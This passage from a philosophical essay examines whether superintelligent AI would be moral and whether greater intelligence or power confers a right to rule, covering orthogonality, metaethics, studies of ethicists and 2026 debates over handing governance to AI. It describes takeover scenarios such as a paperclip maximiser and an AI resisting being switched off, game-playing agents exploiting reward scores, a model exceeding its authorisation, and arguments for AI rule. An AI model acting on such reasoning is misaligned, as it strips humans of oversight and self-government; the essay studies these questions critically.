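People who dislike these results can reject the rule instead of disputing the AI's interests. The rule of equal welfare already favours the human heavily, perhaps too heavily, since it gives up two-fifths of the welfare the pair could have had. Higher status for the AI could also weaken that protection. If its double status entitled it to twice the human's welfare, the human would get about 69 units instead of 90.

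The example suggests why Shulman and Bostrom are interested in compromises. If the human is guaranteed 30 units and the AI gets the other 70, the human's welfare rises from 3.2 to about 5.5, and total welfare falls only about 3 per cent below its maximum.

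## Whether greater intelligence brings better morals

DeGrazia's post-persons are impartial and almost never weak-willed only because he wrote them that way. Many people expect much the same of a superintelligence, reasoning that a mind far better than ours at everything else would also be better at ethics, and so would treat us well.

Good conduct requires knowing what is right, caring about it, and acting on it. Suppose a man has promised to help his brother move house on Saturday, and then receives a better invitation. He might not realise that the promise still binds him, he might realise it and not care, or he might care and stay in bed anyway. Intelligence would probably help him see what he owes his brother, and it might help him plan around his laziness, say by asking a friend to wake him, but it is much less clear that it would make him care.

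### From moral truth to good conduct

The hope for a good superintelligence can be set out as an argument:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is moved to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be moved to do what is right.

Philosophers call the first premise moral realism and the third moral internalism. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls the combined premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He thinks they may all be true but is sceptical.

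Specialists disagree about both premises. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. About 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. A survey can't settle whether the premises are true, but the argument depends on a combination of views that most specialists don't accept.

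The second premise is easier to accept if people find moral truths by reasoning than if some of those truths require experience. A machine that had never felt anything might predict exactly when people will scream without grasping what is bad about pain. Dung does not contest the premise, since few philosophers now defend general scepticism about moral knowledge.

Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't guarantee good conduct, because on many versions of internalism other motives can defeat the moral one, as they do when the man stays in bed. A superintelligence that did act rightly might still be bad for humans. Häggström points to Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of value. In that case, a perfectly moral machine would have strong reasons to turn all matter, including humans, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

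### The orthogonality thesis

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people want mainly for what it buys. In his best-known illustration, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

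Häggström explains why even a very intelligent machine might never give up its goal of making paperclips. Suppose something prompts the machine to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges both goals by how many paperclips they would lead it to make. It would make fewer if it cared about ecosystems, so it keeps the goal it has. Dung compares the machine to someone who wants their football team to win. That person has a reason to keep this goal, since without it they might join the other side.

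There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the paperclip maker agrees, the machine will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker calculates that agreeing will result in more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. Its behaviour improves, but only because it was threatened and bribed.

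The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal of this kind, which would be impossible if the Tall Order is true.

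He also describes a middle position, which he takes from Stuart Armstrong. According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine that reflects on its goals could settle on almost any goals. If the Tall Order is true, it will always settle on the one correct morality. The middle position is that there may be a few sets of goals it could settle on, some much better for us than others. Designers would then have to start the machine with goals close enough to a good set.

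The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so intelligence and good morals could still go together most of the time. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people establish this modest claim and then write as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. That is a fair criticism of some arguments for AI risk, but the modest claim is enough to refute the view that a superintelligence would have to be good.

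Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways greater intelligence might strongly tend to bring better morals. A clever machine might treat people well because doing so benefits the machine, because it has a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it values human welfare for its own sake. They judged each route either insufficient or unlikely unless someone deliberately designed the machine that way. The first is the easiest to imagine and probably the least reassuring, since a machine that treats people well only for its own benefit has no reason to continue once the benefit ends.

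### Whether moral skill comes with moral goals

Dung examines two defences of the idea that a superintelligence would be moral. One is that people who learn quickly and reason carefully about other things should, other things being equal, also reason better about right and wrong. The philosopher Peter Railton adds evidence from psychopaths, whose moral failings seem to go with cognitive deficits. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so it would be hard to remove the second without damaging the first. Railton doesn't say that this makes an immoral superintelligence impossible, but he may have shown that it is unlikely.

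Dung replies that this misreads the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals but allows a link between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world. But if its only final goal were making paperclips, it would have no motive to act on their conclusions, however skilled at ethics it became.

But humans reflect on their final goals and sometimes change them, which suggests that a machine might too. Dung offers two answers. The first is that perhaps our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers put a cause above food, and few people would describe everything they value as a means to eating and breathing. The second answer is better. Humans and AI systems are very different, so goals might be independent of intelligence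 in machines even if they aren't in us.

He finds some support for this in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to increase a score that its designers have chosen. Designers can train a system to excel at pursuing almost any score, however pointless. Programs that play video games have collected points by going round in circles forever instead of playing as intended, and their great skill didn't lead them to do anything more sensible.

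Dung cautions that nobody knows whether training on any score could produce a system that handles a wide range of real-world problems, and that his point may not apply to systems trained by other methods. He also assumes that the score determines the system's goals, which it may not. A program rewarded for leaving mazes might learn to head for green doors if all the exits happened to be green. That would be no reason to expect good goals, though, since nobody would have chosen the goal the program learned.

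Part of Railton's suggestion remains plausible. Children seem to learn what cruelty is partly by minding when someone gets hurt, and if a machine had to learn ethics the same way, it might develop moral skill and moral concern together. According to Dung, a critic would have to show that a system needs certain final goals to have, or to learn, certain abilities. Nobody has yet shown this for machines.

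### What internalism guarantees

The other defence Dung examines is the argument from moral truths. To make his task harder, he assumes strong internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. It then seems that a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would have to be motivated by it.

He answers by asking what internalists make of amoralists. A professor of moral philosophy might publish excellent work, give sound advice, and feel no pull towards doing what she says people ought to do. Strong internalists usually accept that someone could behave like this, but they deny that she is making real moral judgements. On their view, she either uses "ought" in inverted commas, to report what other people call wrong, or hasn't fully grasped the concept. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict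 that learning more ethics will make anyone good.

If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist will likewise say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

A defender could reply that such a machine isn't a superintelligence, because if it can't make real moral judgements, it doesn't know the moral truth and so isn't better than us at every cognitive task. But on the accounts Dung discusses, the amoralist lacks the right connection between her judgements and her motives, and she may be as intelligent as anyone. The reply also makes very little practical difference, since a machine denied the name "superintelligence" would be just as good at chemistry, strategy and persuasion, and just as dangerous.

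Dung mainly rebuts two arguments that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral. This leaves open how likely an immoral one is and how hard it would be to build a moral one on purpose.

### One word, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the usual warning as follows:

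1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means general intelligence of the human kind, only more of it, and humans can step back and ask whether what they are doing is worthwhile. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use the word in different senses, and they think one of the premises is false if both use it in the same sense.

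Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier. It isn't dangerous because it can't consider anything beyond the board. It could become dangerous only if it could consider such things, for example that it can't win if somebody switches it off. They ask why a machine that could realize this would not also realize that some things matter more than winning.

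Häggström replies that all the reasoning in the frightening scenarios is instrumental, even when it is wide-ranging. The machine thinks about its off switch because being switched off would stop it winning. It could also consider the claim that killing everyone is bad without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes a being less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. In the same way, Häggström argues, a machine that cares only about winning at Go would reject as false the claim that killing all humans has "negative utility", since for that machine the phrase means fewer wins.

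This last step addresses a different claim, because Müller and Cannon presumably meant that the killing would be morally bad whatever the machine wanted. Häggström does better when he gives the phrase a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goals, such as breaking the Ten Commandments or reducing the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world. The machine can then recognize that the killing would be bad in that sense without being motivated to avoid it.

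Müller and Cannon considered repairing the argument by supposing that the machine has moral insight without moral motivation. They objected that this claim needs its own argument, and that anyone who adopts it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They are right about the first point, but on Dung's reading, a large part of the thesis is that insight without motivation is possible. Once a defender says so explicitly, both premises can refer to the same kind of intelligence, and the dispute is again about whether moral knowledge must motivate whoever has it.

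The charge also matters less for safety than it might seem. Dung notes that an AI could perhaps overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it were better than us in a few strategically important areas. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

### Ethics professors

We have no superintelligences to observe, but we can observe ethicists, who know far more about ethics than most of us. If knowing what is right tends to make people do it, we would expect ethicists to behave somewhat better. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reviews a series of studies, all led by Schwitzgebel, Rust or both, that compare ethicists with other philosophers and sometimes with professors in other fields.

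They checked voting records in five US states, sent professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates, and noted who slammed doors or left cups behind at philosophy conferences. They also surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The first row below shows an opinion. The other rows show conduct, which the professors reported themselves except in the email row.

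| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Replied to the student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Registered as organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
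| Out of touch with their mother for over 30 days | 10% | 11% | 8% |

Of 18 measures, 15 showed no statistically significant difference. The two charity measures gave conflicting results, and the remaining measure suggested that ethicists did worse. Among obscure philosophy books that were off the library shelves, 8.5 per cent of the ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, against 5.7 per cent of the others. That study counted books, not borrowers, so it is weak evidence about professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 of the measures and found norm-breaking conduct in 20.8 per cent of 8,477 observations of ethicists and 21.1 per cent of 9,568 observations of other philosophers.

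The row on meat is the most informative. Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to think that eating meat is bad, but the difference in what they had eaten the night before was small enough to be chance. Ethicists did look better on a secondary measure, with 27 per cent saying they never ate the meat of mammals, compared with 20 and 14 per cent in the other groups. Across all the issues, ethicists' conduct correlated with their stated opinions about as weakly as everyone else's, at 0.20 compared with 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

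Some of the norms are debatable, and people flatter themselves in surveys. Schwitzgebel and Rust also acknowledge that they may have measured the wrong things, since they have no data on who speaks gently to their children. When they wrote, nobody outside their group had checked the results. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) reports that another team later replicated the work by surveying 417 professors in German-speaking countries, and again found little difference between how ethicists and other professors behaved.

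These studies test moral expertise, not intelligence. Professors are presumably all fairly clever, so comparing them with one another can't show whether clever people in general behave better. But the hope for a good superintelligence depends on knowledge of what is right leading to right action, and ethicists have spent their careers studying what is right. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) treat their results as a challenge, though only a prima facie one, to the view that intellectual reasoning has substantial power over moral behaviour.

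### The Nuremberg defendants and the physicists

In 1945 Gustave Gilbert, the prison psychologist at the Nuremberg trials, gave the accused Nazi leaders a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue intelligence test, on which the population average is 100. According to The Vintage News (2016), the 21 defendants averaged 128, a score that only about 2.2 per cent of people reach. History Room (2021) lists scores from 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, who had run the central bank, to 106 for Julius Streicher, the publisher of an antisemitic newspaper. Hermann Göring scored 138.

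The tests show that someone with a very high score can help run a murderous regime, which is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees decency. They can't show that intelligence makes people worse, or even that it makes no difference. Gilbert tested men who had risen to run ministries and armies, and one would expect such men to score well in any country. He had no comparison group of equally senior officials who had refused to serve. The scores also don't correspond to guilt. The tribunal acquitted Schacht, who scored highest, but hanged Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who came second with 141, and Streicher, who came last.

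When the press first published the figures, many readers complained that the numbers glorified the bad guys, according to CNN Money's *The President's daily decision, how Gotti got to the top, homicidal honchos* (1991). The complaint makes sense only if a high score is a kind of moral credit, so it is a small example of inferring goodness from ability.

Dung opens a summary of his paper for a general audience with an example in which greater intelligence does seem to bring better morals. It comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, while much of the population went along with him. Dung names Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. The pattern suggests that what made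 these people good at physics also helped them see what was wrong with Nazism.

The example has some force, but there are other explanations. Many of the scientists who left, Einstein among them, were Jewish or had Jewish families, and they needed no special insight to oppose a government that was dismissing and threatening them. Famous scientists could also find posts abroad more easily than a bus driver. A fairer test would compare gifted and ordinary people who were equally safe and equally free to leave. There were also clearer exceptions than Heisenberg, who never joined the Nazi Party. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, enthusiastically supported Hitler, and the philosopher Martin Heidegger endorsed Nazism.

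Aaronson's example and Gilbert's defendants don't conflict. Intelligence may make people somewhat more likely to see through a bad ideology, as in Aaronson's example, even though some very intelligent people serve one, as Gilbert's defendants did. A tendency this weak would not be much protection against a single machine with enormous power.

### Rating a machine's morals

Ordinary people seem to expect more intelligent machines to be more moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) tested this in nine experiments with about 3,900 participants. In one, 331 people in the UK read a short text about what experts supposedly predict. Half read that AI would probably surpass the most intelligent humans, and half read that it would never become intelligent in the way humans are. Everyone then rated future AI on scales from 1 to 7.

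Myers and Everett report that the average rating for morality was 3.20 among those who had read the optimistic text and 2.57 among the others. Trust rose from 3.26 to 3.80, but perceived danger also rose, from 4.05 to 5.08. The optimistic group thought more intelligence would bring somewhat more morality, but still expected AI to be less moral than an average human.

In another experiment, 374 people read about a single imaginary system, OmegaAI, which either found a promising vaccine or produced biological nonsense. They rated the successful system 3.65 for morality and the failed one 2.72, although designing a vaccine shows nothing about a system's aims. Trust ratings differed much more, at 4.63 and 3.10. Later experiments defined intelligence purely as skill in achieving goals, and separated knowing what is right from being motivated to do it. Participants expected a more intelligent agent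 to have more of both. They may have good grounds for expecting more moral knowledge, but according to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence does not imply greater motivation to do what is right.

The public may be roughly right that more intelligent AI systems currently have better morals. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, which they attribute to developers' extensive efforts to train their models to behave well. If so, people who infer good morals from intelligence are reaching a fairly accurate conclusion for the wrong reason, and they will misjudge intelligent models that have not been trained this way.

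People also rate the moral advice of some models highly. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to judge ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

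A high rating of this kind is inconclusive evidence that the advice is good, since readers may favour whatever is fluent and considerate in tone. It is very little evidence of what the system would do. A columnist can tell a reader to return a lost wallet without having had to return one. A model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing can give answers people approve of whatever its own goals are, if it has any, and Dung's amoral professor would presumably get excellent ratings too. Even real moral expertise would not settle whether the expert has any right to rule.

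To learn how a system behaves, we have to watch it do a task that gives it some opportunity to overstep. Suppose a developer tests a new model this way and finds that it sometimes goes beyond what it was authorised to do. Rating the model's advice could not have revealed that. The result wouldn't show that greater intelligence had made the model behave worse. The model might have misunderstood its limits, or understood them and given them too little weight. More intelligence might well correct a misunderstanding, but there is no good reason to expect it to make the model give its limits more weight.

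## Whether better judgement or greater power gives a right to rule

A superintelligence could judge better than any human, and be good, without having any right to tell people what to do. People have claimed this right for both the strong and the wise, and the claim for the strong is easier to rebut.

### Might and right

In Plato's *Republic*, a teacher of rhetoric named Thrasymachus tells Socrates that justice is the advantage of the stronger, because every government makes laws that suit itself and then calls it just to obey them. Socrates points out that rulers make mistakes. If a ruler orders something that will harm him, his subjects act justly by obeying the law but unjustly by failing to benefit the stronger. Thrasymachus replies that someone who makes a mistake isn't, at that moment, a ruler in the strict sense. But this defines a ruler by skill instead of strength, and Socrates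 answers that skills such as medicine aim at the good of the patient, not the doctor. Thrasymachus objects that shepherds fatten sheep for people to eat. That is a fair description of how many governments treat their subjects, but it doesn't give the subjects a duty to obey.

In 416 BC, Athens sent a fleet to the small neutral island of Melos and demanded that it submit. In Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys decline to argue that they have a right to their empire. They say that justice is a question only between equals in strength, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it. The Melians refused to submit, and the Athenians eventually killed the men and enslaved the women and children. The envoys mostly avoid claims about right, although people often cite the dialogue for the view that might makes right. They give the Melians a strong reason to surrender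 but don't suggest that it would be wrong to resist.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a reason of this kind can't turn into a duty:

1. Suppose that force gives a right to be obeyed.
2. Then the right lasts only as long as the force does, and passes to anyone who becomes stronger.
3. So anyone who can disobey safely may rightly do so.
4. But a duty that binds people only while they can't escape it adds nothing to the fact that they can't escape.
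5. So force gives no right.

Rousseau gives the example of a robber with a pistol at the edge of a wood. The victim is forced to hand over his purse, but he would do no wrong by hiding it if he could.

A superintelligence might be so powerful that nobody could ever disobey it safely. Rousseau's argument would still apply, because it concerns what people would owe if the force were gone, even if it never goes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes took the opposite view of God, whose right to rule he derived from irresistible power. Someone who follows Hobbes might grant an irresistible machine the same right. But then a devil who became stronger than God would gain God's authority, which few believers would accept.

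### Rule by those who know

Plato thought that knowledge gives a better claim to rule than power does. He compares the city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation, and who dismiss the one man who has as a useless stargazer. He concludes that philosophers should rule, but they need more than intelligence. They study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, then serve fifteen years in lesser offices, before they grasp what goodness is and take charge at about fifty. They own no private property and govern reluctantly. People who hope for a benevolent superintelligence often imagine a similar ruler, one that knows what is good and wants nothing for itself.

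The comparison with a ship leaves out the choice of destination. A navigator knows how to reach Syracuse, but the passengers decided to go there. Plato would answer that philosophers also know which destinations are worth reaching. Even so, passengers usually choose to board, and a navigator who forced people aboard for their own good would need further justification.

John Stuart Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and the educated to have more than one. In an 1859 pamphlet, he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, about three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman. In a town of 700 unskilled labourers, 200 skilled labourers and 100 professionals with six votes each, the professionals would be a tenth of the voters but have about 35 per cent of the votes. Mill insisted that the educated must never have enough extra votes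 to pass laws in their own favour against everyone else. Britain gave some university graduates and business owners a second vote until Parliament abolished the practice in 1948.

Mill's limit would prevent a superintelligence from having more votes than all humans together, even if his scale seemed to justify it. The limit is arguably unnecessary for a machine with no interests of its own, but Mill had another objection to such a ruler. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything for a passive people, and he asked what sort of human beings would develop under him. Mill thought people learn to think about the common good by taking part in public business. If he was right, people under such a ruler would lose this chance to learn even if every decision was correct.

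### Brennan's incompetent jury

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, which is rule by those who know more, or extra political power for them. In the strongest form of his case, in *Against Democracy* (2016), he appeals to people's right to competent decision-makers, and does not claim that knowing more gives anyone a right to rule. He compares voters to the jury in a murder trial. If the jurors ignored the evidence, or convicted the defendant because they disliked him, enforcing their verdict would be unjust. Elections also impose serious decisions by force on people who cannot opt out, so Brennan argues that ignorant or irrational voters should not have power over them.

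He discusses several ways to reduce such voters' power, including a qualifying exam, extra votes for those who pass a test, and a council of experts that can veto laws but not make them. In a more unusual proposal, everyone votes, takes a short test of political facts, and gives details such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had scored full marks, and the government acts on that estimate.

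Defenders of democracy can reply with Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 1,001 voters face a question with two possible answers, and each has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the right one, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance, the majority will almost always be right. But the theorem works in reverse when voters do worse than chance. At 49 per cent each, the majority is right only about 26 per cent of the time. Brennan thinks that voters make the same systematic mistakes about matters such as trade. If so, their votes also fail to meet the theorem's assumption of independence.

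The same mathematics limits how far an excellent judge should outweigh everyone else. If judges err independently and each answer is equally likely beforehand, the best weight for each judge is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. A machine that is right 99 times in 100 gets a weight of ln 99, or about 4.6. A person who is right 60 times in 100 gets ln 1.5, or about 0.41. So if twelve such people all disagree with the machine, their answer should prevail. Real people share many of their errors, so it would usually take more than twelve to outweigh the machine, but being the best judge is still not enough to justify judging alone.

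Brennan's critics also worry that any test would favour groups that are already better off. Southern US states used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. Brennan answers that a test can be abused without being wrong in principle, and he favours epistocracy only if it turns out to govern better than democracy. His argument could also be used against all human voters. If a machine were a far more competent juror than any human, a defendant might claim a right to be tried by it. Brennan could reply that a defendant has a right only to a competent enough jury, not the most competent one available.

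### What makes an expert the boss

David Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know more about them than others. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he denies that knowing more, or even being correct, entitles anyone to rule. A neighbour who understands money may be right that you should sell your car, but that doesn't entitle her to sell it.

Estlund also argues that those who use political power to force others must be able to justify it in a way that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. A Catholic and an atheist might agree that some people are wiser than others about how to live but disagree about who the wiser people are, so neither has to accept rule by those the other considers wise. Estlund thinks majority voting can meet this condition, provided it tends to reach better decisions than picking an answer at random.

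Brennan tries to avoid Estlund's question by saying only that the incompetent are not boss. He doesn't quite avoid it, because once the incompetent have lost their votes, the remaining voters rule them, and the excluded can still ask what entitles the others to do so. Reasonable people will also disagree about what belongs on the test. Estlund's own condition has a weakness too, because someone has to decide which points of view are reasonable, and he doesn't want to leave that to a vote.

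Estlund does allow for authority without actual consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help her with the wounded. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks refusing wouldn't release him from her authority. A supporter of AI rule could say that humanity would be in the passenger's position if a machine were the only thing that could stop a deadly pandemic. That may well be true, but the attendant's authority covers the rescue and ends when the ambulances arrive.

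Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the one most favourable to rule by a superior mind. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that a person normally has authority over others if they would do better at what they already have reason to do by following that person's directives than by relying on their own judgement. They should then let a directive replace their own weighing of the reasons, rather than treat it as one more reason to weigh.

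Suppose a patient has to answer 200 yes-or-no questions about her treatment. She would get 70 per cent right by herself, a medical system would get 95 per cent right, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on about 64 questions, and the system would be right on about 57 of these. If she followed the system only when she agreed with it, she would still get 70 per cent right.

But Raz's condition also limits authority. It applies to one person and one subject at a time, so a pharmacologist who understands a drug better than the government does may have no duty to accept the government's view of its safety. In a 2006 essay, Raz added that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is a plausible example. A superintelligence might therefore gain authority over much of medicine and engineering but none over whom people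 marry. People must also be able to find out whether an authority meets the condition, which is difficult if they understand much less than the authority does.

Stephen Darwall objects that Raz hasn't explained authority. An investor who ignores an excellent financial adviser is foolish, but she doesn't wrong the adviser, and the adviser can't demand that she obey. Raz's theory is more convincing when other people are at risk. Drivers already owe it to others not to run them over, and they may need traffic rules to avoid doing so. The theory is least convincing when an expert claims authority over someone for that person's own good.

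### If most people became far more intelligent

Many countries let courts appoint guardians for adults who can't manage money or understand medical decisions. In a 1979 article on people with mild intellectual disabilities, the philosopher Daniel Wikler pointed out that very gifted people might be as far above average people as average people are above some adults with guardians. If a gap in intelligence justifies guardianship, the gifted would seem entitled to act as guardians for everyone else.

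An obvious reply is that competence is a threshold. An adult needs enough ability to run an ordinary life, and having more gives nobody a claim over those who have enough. But Wikler noticed that the threshold depends on how hard a society makes ordinary life. Companies write leases and tax authorities design forms for people of roughly average ability. In a 2009 essay, he considered what would happen if most people enhanced their intelligence. They would probably rearrange society to suit themselves, and a person of today's normal ability might then be unable to follow a lease or hold a job. Could the majority then declare such people incompetent, for the same reason that today's majority declares some people incompetent?

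Enhanced people could take decisions away from those who struggle to cope if a majority may make life as difficult as it likes. Allen Buchanan has argued that it may not, because a society's choice of economic and social arrangements partly determines who counts as disabled, and is therefore a matter of justice. On this view, the enhanced would have to consider simpler leases, or advisers to explain the complicated ones, before taking away anyone's decisions. The United Nations convention on the rights of people with disabilities, adopted in 2006, similarly requires states to support people in exercising their legal capacity.

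Even if some unenhanced people needed guardians, that would not give the enhanced a right to rule. A guardian gets her powers from a court rather than from her intelligence. The court can remove her, and she must use her powers for the benefit of one particular person. Wikler's example is more worrying as a warning about power, because the enhanced could make others incompetent and then use that incompetence to justify ruling them. An economy run by AI systems might make everyone incompetent without anyone intending it.

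### Alexander's case for handover

In November 2026 these questions became part of a public quarrel about handover, the idea that humans should choose to let AI systems direct society. The blogger Scott Alexander had recently defended the idea in *Against Against Handover*, on Astral Codex Ten. He rejects successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity, and distinguishes handover from it. Supporters of handover want AI in charge because they think humans would be better off.

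Alexander treats the state as a provider of services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. We would let robots collect rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people do, and he sees no reason to treat the president, who is supposedly a public servant, differently. He suspects that people find the idea of a robot president disturbing because they think of leadership as having one of their own kind on top.

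The comparison is good but limited, because refuse collectors don't have authority over anyone. A state decides which services people will get and who will pay for them, using force if necessary, and most of politics is disagreement about those decisions.

The weakest of the five arrangements Alexander describes is "Kemalist AI", in which military AI systems are loyal to democracy rather than to any official. He argues that would-be tyrants now fail because the workers and soldiers they need believe in democracy. Once machines can replace both, whoever commands the machines could seize power. Requiring several officials to approve each order wouldn't help much, because the officials could conspire. So the safest soldiers would be machines that refuse undemocratic orders, much as he thinks human soldiers do now.

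This argument is about who or what should control force, so it doesn't rely on anyone's superior wisdom. It may be the hardest of his arguments to answer, since someone or something will control those weapons. But a machine loyal to democracy has to decide what democracy requires when people disagree about it. The Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic, seized power from elected governments in 1960 and 1980.

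In Alexander's next arrangement, an AI stands for president against human candidates. He supposes that it is smarter than they are, cannot lie, wants only to serve, and has policies closer to yours than theirs are. He asks whether you would reject it because it runs in a data centre. If it wins, it has an answer to Estlund's question, because the voters made it boss and can presumably vote it out again. But Alexander stipulates the AI's virtues, whereas real voters would have to judge whether it had them, and might also wonder about the company that built it.

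Such a president would also be hard to hold responsible. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, argues that states could already grant AI systems legal personality, as they do for companies, but shouldn't, partly because makers could shift blame onto a machine that owns nothing. Courts can imprison a corrupt human president, but it isn't clear what they could do to an AI president that would matter to it.

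A third arrangement gives every citizen an AI representative, which learns their political views and votes as they would if they were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate. The citizen can always overrule it. Brennan's scheme also estimates, by statistical means, what an informed public would want, but citizens cannot overrule the estimate. The right to overrule does a lot to preserve self-government, provided people keep using it.

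Alexander's strongest arrangement is called "God". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying that if we built a godlike AI and satisfied ourselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the aims we want it to have, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity.

### Consent and self-government

In an essay published on 11 November, the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes someone at a large AI company casually telling her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but he could see no other. Teslo objects that people in such a world would live in comfort but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

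Alexander could answer the objection about consent by holding a vote, at least for his weaker arrangements. A vote would do less to justify a permanent ruler. If 60 per cent of people voted for one, the other 40 per cent would live under a government they could never remove, and so would everyone born later. Rousseau argued that even if a man could give away his own freedom, he could not give away his children's. Nobody consents to the state they are born into, but people born in a democracy can help change its laws and dismiss its leaders. Under a permanent handover, they could do so only if the AI let them.

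Teslo's other complaint, about self-government, would remain even if everyone consented. In Alexander's view, a government exists to help individuals reach their goals, so people lose nothing important if a better government replaces one they controlled. He could add that individuals have very little control anyway. One estimate put the average chance of casting the deciding vote in the 2008 US presidential election at about one in 60 million. A voter who gave up that chance for much better hospitals might seem to have made a very good trade.

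But people can value having a share in a decision without expecting to settle it alone. A choir member barely affects the choir's volume, but would still lose something if a recording replaced the choir. Citizens can also form unions, start parties and persuade one another, and these activities have much less point if they produce only advice that a ruler may ignore. Whether self-government is worth having worse hospitals depends on how much worse they are. It would be hard to tell a parent whose child died of a preventable disease that self-government was worth it, but it would be just as hard to say how many lives saved would justify a people giving it up permanently.

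Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, gives a different reason for refusing in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*. He says his neighbour's better judgement does not take away his standing as a citizen, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should. This is close to Jefferson's point about Newton. Ball also argues that humans should remain in charge because they built civilisation and are the stewards of what they inherited. This argument seems weaker, because a newborn has built nothing but will have as good a claim to a vote as anyone, and hereditary kings also used to cite long possession.

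### What the companies said

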